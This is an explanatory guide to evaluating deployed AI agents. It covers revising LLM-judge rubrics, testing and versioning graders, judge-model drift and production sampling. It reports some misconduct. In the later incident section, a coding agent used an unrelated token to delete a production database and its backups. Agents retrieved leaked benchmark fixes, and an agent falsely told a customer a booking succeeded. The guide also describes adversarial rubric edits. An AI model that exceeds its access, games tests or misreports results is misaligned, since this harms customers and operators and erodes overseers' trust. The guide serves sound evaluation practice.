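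The figures also imply that the revised judge wrongly flags about 15% of correct runs, down from about 25%. If only 5% of runs were faulty, its precision would fall from 0.71 to about 0.23.

### How models build rubrics

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider research. Experts, a model or both together can write a rubric. The criteria can come from the task's requirements, outside knowledge such as laws and professional standards, or the behaviour of the models the rubric will grade. Methods that use the models' behaviour are the closest to revising a rubric, and they differ mainly in what they compare.

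Roy and colleagues start from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. A model lists 5 to 15 differences for each pair, and the method merges similar ones. On one dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 20. But a common difference between answers may not explain which one people prefer. For example, answers often differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. The method then keeps only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher.

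RubricCraft compares several attempts at the same task. In one example, the user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One agent writes formulas and another pastes in the numbers, and both get full marks because no criterion covers the difference. The comparison reveals this gap, and a model adds a criterion requiring totals that update when the data changes.

RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the source file alone. This improvement is weak evidence for the repair loop, because RubricCraft's first drafts did about as well as the repaired versions, and the model that wrote those drafts was also given the reference solution's changes to the file.

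Other methods generate new criteria while an agent is still in training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria as comparisons between answers expose new errors, including criteria that penalise needless detail. *DRACO* (2026) derives criteria from the agent's trajectory. It instructs the model not to penalise steps that the environment requires, such as a short closing message after the agent marks a task as complete, because a model that didn't know the environment could easily mistake them for faults.

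### Revision tested on held-out cases

Independent tests show that revising a rubric can help, but less reliably than Judgment Labs' result might suggest. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) used essays that people had already scored. In each of ten rounds, a model graded ten essays, compared its scores and explanations with the human scores, and proposed a new rubric. The method kept the new rubric only if it brought the model's scores closer to the human scores on 100 other essays. A final test used essays that were not part of the revision.

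Revising the rubric helped four of five models on one dataset, ASAP, but only two of five on the other, TOEFL11. Harada and colleagues measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large differences in score more heavily. In one set of results, revising the official rubric raised agreement from 0.26 to 0.46 on ASAP but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.56 on TOEFL11. Revising a one-line instruction to rate the essay from 1 to 6 raised agreement on ASAP from 0.17 to 0.48, well above the official rubric's 0.26 before revision. There may have been less to fix on TOEFL11, where agreement was already fairly high.

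Roy and colleagues also used held-out data, with 3,000 pairs of answers from each dataset. Selecting criteria that matched human preferences raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The improvement came from dropping poor criteria rather than rewriting them. An earlier method, Auto-Rubric, reached 68.7%.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) report the closest test to the refund case. They revised a rubric for customer-service runs from *τ-bench*, using the benchmark's comparison of final databases as the label instead of human verdicts. They used 85 runs to propose revisions and 26 to choose between them, then tested the revised rubric on 62 runs of other tasks.

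| | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances among 52 failed runs | 9 | 6 |
| False rejections among 10 successful runs | 8 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 77.4% |

The revised rubric caught three more failures and introduced no new errors. In one of the three, a booking tool had returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the booking was successful. A difference of three runs is too small to rule out chance (p = 0.248). Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the 26 runs used to choose the rubric and by 4.8 points on the held-out runs. Both samples are small, but a smaller gain on held-out runs is expected when a developer picks the version that scores best on a particular set.

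The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and still performed poorly after the revision. With either rubric, it rejected eight of the ten successful runs. A grader that marked every run as a failure would have been more accurate, at 83.9%. Adding four labelled examples to the original rubric raised false acceptances from 9 to 17.

Examples can help other judges, though. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added context and three examples to essay rubrics in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. For one set of essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on the essays' organisation from 0.497 to 0.544 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.547 to 0.529, so a revision that improves agreement for one judge may reduce it for another.

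## Testing a revised grader before it replaces the old one

The stricter refund criterion from the previous section caught three more faulty runs, but it also raised the number of runs the grader failed from 24 to 33 in 100. The agent's reported pass rate would drop from 76% to 67% in the week of the edit, although the agent hadn't changed. A manager who compared the two weeks might wrongly conclude that the agent had got worse and withdraw it.

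A revision can also go wrong in ways that don't show in the pass rate. The new grader may do well only on the examples that inspired the edit. Someone may later delete the rule about return numbers because it looks like clutter, which would bring back the six false rejections. The rubric may also come to reward whatever the current agent usually does. A revised grader therefore needs testing before release, like any other software.

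### What happens when a model reviews a rubric

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded 108 reports on the security of simulated cloud systems, 36 correct and 72 flawed. A report passed only if it met every criterion. Their hand-written rubric passed 97% of the correct reports. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 review the rubric four times for gaps and ambiguities, without labels. The final version passed 6% of the correct reports in one trial and 11% in another. Most of the new criteria required advice on fixing the problems, which the task had not requested.

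The same kind of review undid an earlier fix. A model had used labelled reports to revise a second rubric. The revised rubric included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and it caught all 12 reports that omitted a problem the rubric's author hadn't anticipated. Opus deleted the question for nearly every system, calling it "vague" in one note. The rubric then caught only three of the 12 reports in one trial and one in the other.

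In another experiment, tests written by a model didn't reveal such problems. The model tried to repair an overly strict rubric by writing test reports and the verdict it expected for each. The judge gave the expected verdict on at least 71 of 72 tests in every round, yet the rubric passed only 6% of the correct reports. The model had included unrequested advice in the reports it expected to pass. One revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate for correct reports to over 80%.

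Asgari and colleagues argue that using the same family of models to revise the rubric and run the agent is particularly risky, because the rubric can absorb the family's habits and the agent then gets credit for them.

### Needless criteria

If a run has to meet every criterion to pass, each unnecessary criterion fails some correct runs. No single criterion may look bad, but if ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct runs, independently of one another, only about 60% of correct runs (0.95^10) will pass.

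If the grader averages the criteria instead, needless ones can lift a wrong answer above a right one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, use this common formula:

score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) ÷ K

Here K is the number of criteria, and each v is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. In the paper's example, the right answer is "Canberra", and the rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores 2/3, while a right answer that meets neither scores 1/3. A shop can avoid this by making the correct refund amount a condition for passing.

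To test whether a criterion is needed, Yang and colleagues have a model write the best answer it can while violating the criterion, then edit that answer as little as possible to meet it. If the edited answer is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. In one example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two steps. A good one-step answer is that 29 is the only one not divisible by 3, and adding a second step doesn't improve it.

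The model has to start from scratch when it writes the answer that breaks the criterion. If it deleted the steps from a two-step answer, only the final choice would remain, and the criterion would wrongly seem valuable.

Yang and colleagues also added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked models to pick the better version. Depending on the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly in 38% to 72% of cases when it compared the rubrics' wording, and in 73% to 91% when it compared answers written to satisfy each rubric.

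Developers should exempt authorisations and safety rules from this test, because it could lead them to treat an eligibility check as unnecessary whenever the refund is correct without one.

### Edits that shift judgments elsewhere

A test set can reveal errors only on the kinds of cases it contains. If the shop tests its grader only on refunds, a rubric that favours short replies might do well in testing, then wrongly fail the longer explanations customers need about store credit.

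Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, measured how large such a shift can be. They looked for rubric edits that preserved a judge's agreement with people on a benchmark but lowered it on other data. Agreement on the other data fell by up to 9.5 points for helpfulness judgments and up to 27.9 points for harmlessness judgments, from 82.6% to 54.7%. In that worst case, agreement on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%. In blind comparisons, people tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so a reviewer who only read the text would probably have approved them.

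These figures show possible rather than typical results. When Ding and colleagues tuned the rubric only to do well on the benchmark, the same judge's agreement elsewhere fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points in three settings and rose by 2.4 in the fourth. Testing on a second benchmark reduced the 9.5-point loss to 4.3 points but left the 27.9-point loss unchanged. A majority vote of three judges reduced the same two losses to 5.8 and 25.7 points.

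Asgari and colleagues saw a similar unintended shift. One model's revision of the grader passed their test because it changed no verdicts on the four cloud systems used in the test. On the other eight systems, the share of correct reports that the grader accepted fell from 95.8% to 70.8%.

### When new wording leaves the verdict unchanged

An edit can also fail to have its intended effect. In the reversal experiment described earlier, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge was one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it usually gave the same verdict on the reversed criterion. It marked 82.4% of Gemma's answers as failing both the criterion and its opposite.

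Some of those double failures may be correct, because an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "warns against the drug". A second test gives stronger evidence of judging errors. It kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge two answers, one written to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The judge got both verdicts right in 186 of 493 pairs and both wrong in 88.

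Stronger judges appear to follow rubrics much more closely. In Asgari and colleagues' tests with Claude 5.5 models, changing the rubric's content moved the share of correct reports that passed from 2% to 100%, while changing the judge usually moved it by only a few points. But even strong judges can react to details that shouldn't matter. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested 35 combinations of judge and benchmark by reversing the numbers attached to a rubric's levels while keeping each level's meaning the same, and the change affected every judge to some degree.

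A developer can check an edit to the grader with pairs of runs that differ only in whether they contain the relevant fault. For the refund criterion, the agent would refund order 1042 in both runs, after checking the eligibility of order 1042 in the first and order 1024 in the second. The new grader should pass the first run and fail the second.

### A release procedure

These risks suggest the following procedure:

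1. **Freeze the grader during a comparison.** If the shop is choosing between two agents, the same version grades both, even if someone finds a flaw halfway through.
2. **Record the version.** The record covers the rubric, judge model, prompt, tools and state-check code, as well as the reason for each criterion.
3. **Test on held-out runs.** These should include correct and faulty runs of every common type of request.
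4. **Rerun all past cases.** Every mistake that an earlier revision fixed becomes a permanent test.
5. **Examine each changed criterion.** An overall score can hide one harmful edit among several good ones.
6. **Regrade old runs.** Scores from different versions don't belong on the same graph.
7. **Keep the old version.** The shop can then return to it if the new one fails in use.

Suppose last month's agent passed 76% of runs under the old grader and this month's passes 70% under the new one. If the new grader passes only 67% of last month's runs, the new agent has improved by three percentage points, even though the reported pass rate fell. Regrading requires the saved trajectory and system state, so if a new criterion needs evidence that the harness didn't keep, the old scores can't be compared with the new ones.

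*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses several of these safeguards while agents and their graders improve together. The grader stays fixed for a set period, and a challenger replaces it only if it scores strictly higher on held-out cases with human or objective labels. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old grader and regrades saved outputs as needed.

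If each grader's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, a new grader that scores higher than the old one can be at most 2η less accurate. With 200 held-out runs and an accuracy of about 88%, η is roughly 4.5 points, so the new grader could be as much as 9 points worse. Comparing the two graders only on the runs where they disagree is more precise.

For the fifth step, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed run equally among the criteria it didn't meet. If F is the set of those criteria, each gets a share of

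1 ÷ |F|

This is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among contributors. A criterion's share counts as credit if the run is faulty and as blame if the run is correct. If the eligibility criterion is the only one that fails a faulty refund run, it gets all the credit, and deleting it would let that run pass. In the experiments, models deleted 186 criteria while reviewing rubrics. Of these, 78 were the only criterion that caught some flawed report, and only two had any blame.

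Asgari and colleagues' most reliable method blocks the deletion of the only criterion that catches a flawed report, and blocks new criteria that fail correct reports. It also prevents automatic changes to any criterion that came from people or labels. With this method, nine of ten series of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality. Without the extra protection, models could still delete the open question about other weaknesses, because each system had only one labelled report that showed the question's value. They recommend at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw. All their judges and revisers were Claude models, so other model families may behave differently.

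### When the judge model changes

A grader can change even if nobody edits the rubric, because the provider may update the judge model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used older and newer versions of three open models to score the same research proposals. Switching to the newer version replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Rerunning the same version also changed the selection, but the update added 12 to 35 percentage points. One new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each.

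*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that newer judges weren't consistently stricter or more lenient. One update of Claude Sonnet shifted essay scores by 45 points, and the next shifted them by 133 points in the opposite direction.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on known cases before it goes into use. If the judge no longer separates good work from bad, the team shouldn't use it. If the ranking has changed, the team should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If all scores have only moved up or down, an adjustment may be enough.

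Some updates happen without notice, so the shop also needs a way to detect them in daily use. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge regularly regrade some items from a fixed, human-labelled set. Changes in the agent can't affect these items' scores, so if the scores change, the judge has changed. This method detected an unannounced model update in all 60 simulated runs. An ordinary significance test repeated after every new item raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

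### VeriEvolve

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) applies freezing and regression testing to state checks that models write. Its main test uses 30 file-management tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark with an expert-written verifier for each task. An expert needs several hours to write a task and its verifier, and VeriEvolve is meant to automate that work.

In the first stage, a model reads the task instruction and the starting files, then describes several possible end states. Some are correct, some are clearly wrong and some are near misses, wrong in only one detail. A program builds each state in a separate copy of the environment. The model writes a state check and corrects it until it accepts at least 90% of the correct states and rejects at least 80% of the near misses. The system then freezes the check.

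In the second stage, the frozen check scores an agent's attempts while another model tries different prompts for planning, acting and inspecting the result. This raised the number of tasks solved, as measured by MCPMark's verifier, from 6 to 18 of 30 for GLM-5.2, the weaker agent, and from 27 to 30 for Claude, the stronger one. Li and colleagues ran each condition once and didn't compare the method with simply making more attempts, which might explain part of the gain.

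The state checks agreed with the outside verifier on all 141 states from the first stage. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model that wrote the checks also chose the states, so both could omit the same requirement. The 122 distinct states that the agents later produced were a better test, and the checks and the verifier agreed on 113 of them:

| | Outside verifier passes the state | Outside verifier fails the state |
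|---|---|---|
| State check passes it | 41 | 3 (false acceptances) |
| State check fails it | 6 (false rejections) | 72 |

These weren't a random sample either, since the system had kept only the state that scored highest in each round.

All three false acceptances came from GLM-5.2, and the third stage used them to revise the checks. In one task, the agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in every empty folder. The state check covered only five of the eight empty folders, so GLM-5.2 passed even though it left out the placeholders in the other three.

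VeriEvolve compared GLM-5.2's result with Claude's correct one and turned the differences into six test cases, paired so that one case in each pair contained a mistake and the other didn't. A model then added the three missing locations to the check. The system would accept the revision only if the new check passed Claude's result, failed GLM-5.2's and still gave the right verdict on every earlier case. When GLM-5.2 tried again under the revised check, it produced a result that the outside verifier also accepted.

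The other two revisions dealt with exact text and a required code fix. Both removed the false acceptance, but GLM-5.2 never solved either task. Two of the six revisions proposed across the three tasks failed regression testing.

VeriEvolve made one further revision, adding a check for a duplicate folder that it treated as the agent's mistake. File-synchronisation software had created the duplicate after the folder run ended. The new check passed the regression tests, which couldn't reveal that the evidence was wrong. Li and colleagues later found the cause and excluded the revision from their results.

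### Why VeriEvolve still needs an outside verifier

VeriEvolve's models never see the outside verifier or its verdicts. But Li and colleagues use the verifier to decide which state checks are accurate enough for the second stage, which accepted results are wrong, and whether Claude's result is a safe reference for a revision. A state check can't tell which of its own accepted results are wrong, because it has already passed them all. In a shop, people who label a sample of runs could take the place of the outside verifier.

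Li and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the two agents could replace the verifier. They flagged any of the 21 final results from GLM-5.2 that had passed the state checks but differed from Claude's. This caught all three false acceptances but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results, because many tasks allow more than one good end state. The method also assumes that the stronger agent's result is correct, but the outside verifier rejected one of the 36 Claude results that passed their state checks across all the environments they studied.

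## What goes wrong when a demo becomes a product

A demo shows that an agent can do a task. Before a shop lets an agent refund real customers, it also needs to know how often the agent fails on requests that nobody prepared, and whether anyone will notice the failures. Tests before launch are often misleading for ordinary engineering reasons, such as test cases that are tidier than real requests or a server that runs out of memory.

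### One good run

An agent that handles 80% of refunds correctly will get through a three-case demo without a mistake about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and when it does, the audience can't tell it apart from an agent that never fails.

Benchmark scores have the same weakness when they come from one run per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using three models and two agent harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so a new version can easily look two or three points better by chance.

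The remedy is to repeat each task and report pass^k alongside the average. The number of runs also limits how low a failure rate a team can claim. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of refunds go wrong, the shop needs about 300 runs without a failure, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would complete 300 runs without failing only about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

Much smaller sets are useful early on. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers of coding agents to wait to build test sets, and to rely on instinct and their own daily use until the agent can handle routine development work. The two recommendations conflict only for prototypes, and a shop whose agent can move money should rely less on instinct than a developer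 trying out a coding agent.

### Requests the test set didn't cover

Shopify's assistant for merchants, Sidekick, builds automated workflows from plain-English requests. Shopify trained a smaller open model for this. Shopify had no conversations to train it on, so engineers took workflows merchants had already built and had a model write a request for each. The new agent matched the existing one on 300 hand-written test cases. Shopify then gave it 1% of real traffic, and the share of its workflows that merchants switched on was 35% lower than for the existing agent.

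The test cases covered what Shopify expected merchants to ask for. Merchants also wanted to edit existing workflows, set up emails and connect outside services, and some only had a question about the feature. To find the weak spots, Shopify tagged each workflow by its trigger, conditions, actions and outside services, then compared the groups' scores. Email workflows accounted for 25% of failures. After adding examples for the weak groups and retraining, Shopify closed the gap in two weeks.

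The share of workflows that merchants switch on is a noisy measure, because a merchant may leave a good workflow off. Shopify therefore used a judge's scores to guide improvements and kept merchants' behaviour as a safeguard. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that the company calibrates Sidekick's judges against real conversations labelled by at least three product experts. Rewriting the judges' prompts raised their agreement with people from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.61, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.69. Shopify treats 0.69 as the most a judge can achieve.

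Toloka, which supplies human labellers to Shopify, reports a similar gain. Prompt changes raised the accuracy of Sidekick's judge for customer-segment queries from 75% to 89% in a month. The labellers didn't see the judge's verdicts, so the verdicts couldn't have influenced their labels. But Toloka sells this service and doesn't give the number of cases.

A test set should also contain requests where the agent should do little or nothing. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it included questions the model should answer from memory, because a test with only questions that need a search rewards a model that always searches. Shopify's merchants who only had a question are a similar case.

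The video-editing company Descript puts restraint first when it evaluates its editing agent. Anthropic's *Descript brings creative taste to agentic video editing with Claude* describes more than 100 test cases from real user requests, weighted towards difficult edits. A judge that Descript has calibrated against people scores whether the agent broke anything, did what the user asked and did it well. Descript's head of AI product reports that users get much angrier when the agent does too much than when it misjudges their taste. Unrequested changes were also the problem that judges in the AgentHorizon test most often missed.

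Descript's replayable tests measure cost, delay, errors and token use as well as quality, according to Zhu and Arasanipalai. A new model could therefore score well on quality and still be too slow or expensive to release. The tests have mostly covered single requests, and Descript is now working on measures for whole editing sessions.

### Test environments that differ from the real one

An agent can cheat by using files left over from earlier trials or material that was in the environment from the start. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs, the agent had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5,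 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

If Opus had needed the published fix every time it retrieved one, closing the leak would have cut its score to about 32%. Its score stayed above that, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without the fix. But the leak had distorted the comparison with Composer, and closing it widened Opus's lead from 12.4 points to 19.

A simulated service can also behave unlike the real one. In Shopify's training data, the name of a search tool had a long prefix that the live system didn't use, and the model treated the two names as different tools. Removing the prefix improved accuracy. The order of the tools in the prompt and the order of the fields in each tool's response also mattered. Shopify had trained its model on one fixed format, so a general-purpose model might be less sensitive to these details. A harness can reduce the problem by replaying responses recorded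 from the live service and comparing them with new ones whenever that service changes.

For some agents, building a realistic environment is most of the work. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, which retells a talk by Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, describes a start-up that wanted a shortcut for testing an agent that repairs faulty servers. The practical answer was to build a simulated server cluster, fill it with realistic data, reproduce past incidents and make it possible to rewind the whole system to a known point.

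Sometimes the test environment is fine, but the team tests a different version of the agent from the one its customers use. Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026 with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes made the product worse, and at first neither its tests nor its staff's daily use reproduced the problems.

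One change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude Code kept losing its record of why it was doing things. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or staff use. A separate change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A test that starts a new session and runs without a break would have been unlikely to trigger the bug, because the session is never idle for an hour.

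In another change, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing showed no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version.

### Timeouts and memory limits

Coding agents run programs, so their scores depend on the computer as well as the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that specifies the memory and processor capacity for each one. Anthropic's system had been stopping any run that exceeded its specification, even for a moment. Its engineers then tried six settings with the same model, agent harness and tasks:

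| Limit on memory and processor | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the specification, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above that level, they let agents use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard software packages. Under a tight limit, the installation runs out of memory before the agent writes any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under a tight or a generous limit, so the choice of limit can change which model looks better.

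The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the run. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores are about the same at either. It also advises scepticism about differences below three points until evaluators document and match their settings. Its engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly at busy hours, but they didn't measure this.

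Infrastructure trouble can also remove tasks from a test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%.

The shop should record payment-service timeouts separately from the agent's bad decisions, because they need different fixes. It should still count both when it measures how many customers got the right refund.

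### A bug that looked like a better model

Buleandra once tested two models as data analysts, and the newer one scored nine points higher. Before sending the result to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the trajectories. The newer model often used a LIMIT clause to cap the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a bug in the evaluation harness. After Buleandra fixed the bug, much of the gain disappeared.

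Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, doesn't name the models, describe the bug or give the corrected difference. The bug may have made the harness fail on very long results. A model that asked for 100 rows would then pass, while one that wrote an equally good query without a limit would fail.

Grading bugs can reward models for ignoring instructions. METR found tasks in its benchmark that told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction failed and did worse than those that ignored it.

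A broken task is easiest to spot when every agent fails it. Anthropic treats a 0% pass rate over many trials as a sign of a bad task, but this check misses broken tasks that agents pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, yet Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% on that benchmark before Cursor closed the leaks. If both figures cover the same tasks, at least about 17% of the benchmark consisted of broken tasks that Opus passed.

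When a score changes, the developer should list the tasks whose results changed and compare the two models' runs on them to find the first step where they differ. If the harness caused the change, the developer should repair it and rerun both models. A known correct solution for each task also helps, since a grader that rejects it must be wrong.

### An agent that deleted a company's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. The founder describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), and the hosting company, Railway, has published its own account.

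A report in the AI Incident Database (2026) describes an agent that ran into a mismatched credential while working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. Instead of asking for help, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume hosted on Railway. It searched the code for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the production database and the attached backups with a single request. The company and its customers spent 30 hours dealing with the consequences.

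Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, explains that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's system accepted the request as it would any request with a valid token. Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane's account says that the agent "confessed in writing". The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible reason afterwards whether or not it is the real one. The request itself is much better evidence of what the agent did.

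A state check on the staging environment could have missed this fault because the damage was elsewhere. Even a perfect grader would have found it only after the deletion. Preventing the deletion would have required a token limited to web domains, or a delay before the deletion took effect. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, according to daily.dev, and offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens.

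Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported another loss in October. An agent had reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition's next season.

### How teams check deployed agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in pilot or full use. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one:

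| Method | Share of 31 respondents |
|---|---|
| People check the output | 74% |
| A model judges the output | 52% |
| Programs apply fixed rules | 42% |

With so few answers, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from roughly 57% to 86%. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions on live traffic. Building a benchmark can take months in regulated fields, where little public data exists. Some results also arrive late. For example, an AI insurance agent's mistake may only show up when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money.

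Most of these agents' runs were much shorter than the runs that make grading hard. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used a largely fixed sequence of tasks. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. Agents have become much more capable since then, so current practice may differ.

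Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases along with a random share of the high-confidence ones. Other teams can divide a daily grading budget the same way.

### Grading 10,000 runs a day

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day, and 500 of the runs are faulty, though the shop doesn't know this. Programs check every run against the ledger and a few rules. They flag 300 of the faulty runs and 190 correct ones. The remaining 9,510 runs pass, including 200 faulty ones.

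An agentic judge then examines all 490 flagged runs and 400 random runs from the rest. It costs $0.40 per run, the same as GPT-5.5 in the AgentHorizon test. It catches 85% of faulty runs and wrongly fails 3.5% of correct ones. People review every run that the judge fails, at $2 per run.

| Check | Runs | Cost per run | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 10,000 | $0.001 | $10 |
| Agentic judge on flagged runs | 490 | $0.40 | $196 |
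| Agentic judge on the random sample | 400 | $0.40 | $160 |
| People, on runs the judge fails | 283 | $2.00 | $566 |
| Total | | | $932 |

Human review is the largest cost. At three minutes each, 283 reviews take about 14 hours, or a working day for two people. The shop could reduce the number of reviews by sending faults already clear from the ledger, such as a second refund on the same order, straight to the staff who correct payments.

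Without the random sample, the shop would confirm about 255 faults a day and might conclude that 2.6% of runs are faulty. The true figure is 5%, and most of the missed faults are in runs that nobody has examined. If an update made the agent skip a check that no program covers, the number of missed faults could double while the number of flags stayed the same.

In the random sample, the judge fails 21 runs, and people confirm that 7 of them are faulty. Because the judge catches only 85% of faults, the sample probably contains 7 ÷ 0.85, or about 8.2. The shop then scales this up from 400 runs to 9,510:

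missed faults ≈ (7 ÷ 0.85) × (9,510 ÷ 400) ≈ 196

This is close to the true number, 200. If the shop had counted all 21 failures without asking people to confirm them, it would have estimated about 500. The programs therefore catch about 60% of faults, a figure the shop couldn't have calculated from the flagged runs alone.

One day's estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 80 to 400 missed faults. After a week at the same rate, the shop would have 49 confirmed faults from 2,800 sampled runs, and the interval would narrow to about 145 to 260 a day. These intervals assume the judge catches 85% of the faults in unflagged runs. People should also read some of the sampled runs that the judge passed, because it may be worse at catching a new kind of fault.

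Sampling over a longer period also makes rare faults more likely to turn up. If one unflagged run in 1,000 contains a particular fault, one day's sample of 400 has a 33% chance of including an example, and a week of daily samples has a 94% chance.

The sample has to be random because complaints and other feedback are biased towards faults that customers notice. But the shop can sample more of an uncommon type of request. If 2% of requests concern store credit, a random sample of 400 contains only about eight of them. The shop could add 50 more, as long as it gives each store-credit run less weight when it estimates the overall fault rate.

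Judging all 10,000 runs would find about 425 of the 500 faults, compared with 262 under the cheaper plan. The judge would cost $4,000 a day and the human reviews about $1,500. The extra spending over the cheaper plan comes to about $28 for each additional fault caught. If an undetected fault costs the shop less than that, the shop can instead use the faults in the random sample to write new program rules, which cost almost nothing to run on every request.

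Toloka describes a similar plan for checking its human labels. Shopify reviews a large share at first and a smaller share as agreement holds. The shop could reduce its own sample in the same way, but it shouldn't stop sampling, because the agent, the judge model and the customers' requests can all change.

### Customer data and credentials

Saving whole trajectories means keeping copies of customers' names, addresses and purchases. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Some teams have contracts that forbid the model's provider from training on such data. The shop also needs to decide how long it keeps trajectories and who may read them.

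Shopify removes identifying details before conversations reach outside labellers, which could destroy evidence if done carelessly. If a program replaced both order 1042 and order 1024 with "[order]", a judge could no longer tell that the agent had checked the wrong one. Replacing them with "order A" and "order B" throughout the run would hide the numbers but keep the two orders distinct.

Staff may not need to read individual runs to answer questions about overall patterns. Anthropic, for example, studied how people use Claude Code through a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions. But a statistical summary can't show whether one customer got the right refund, so the shop still needs a few people with permission to open individual records.

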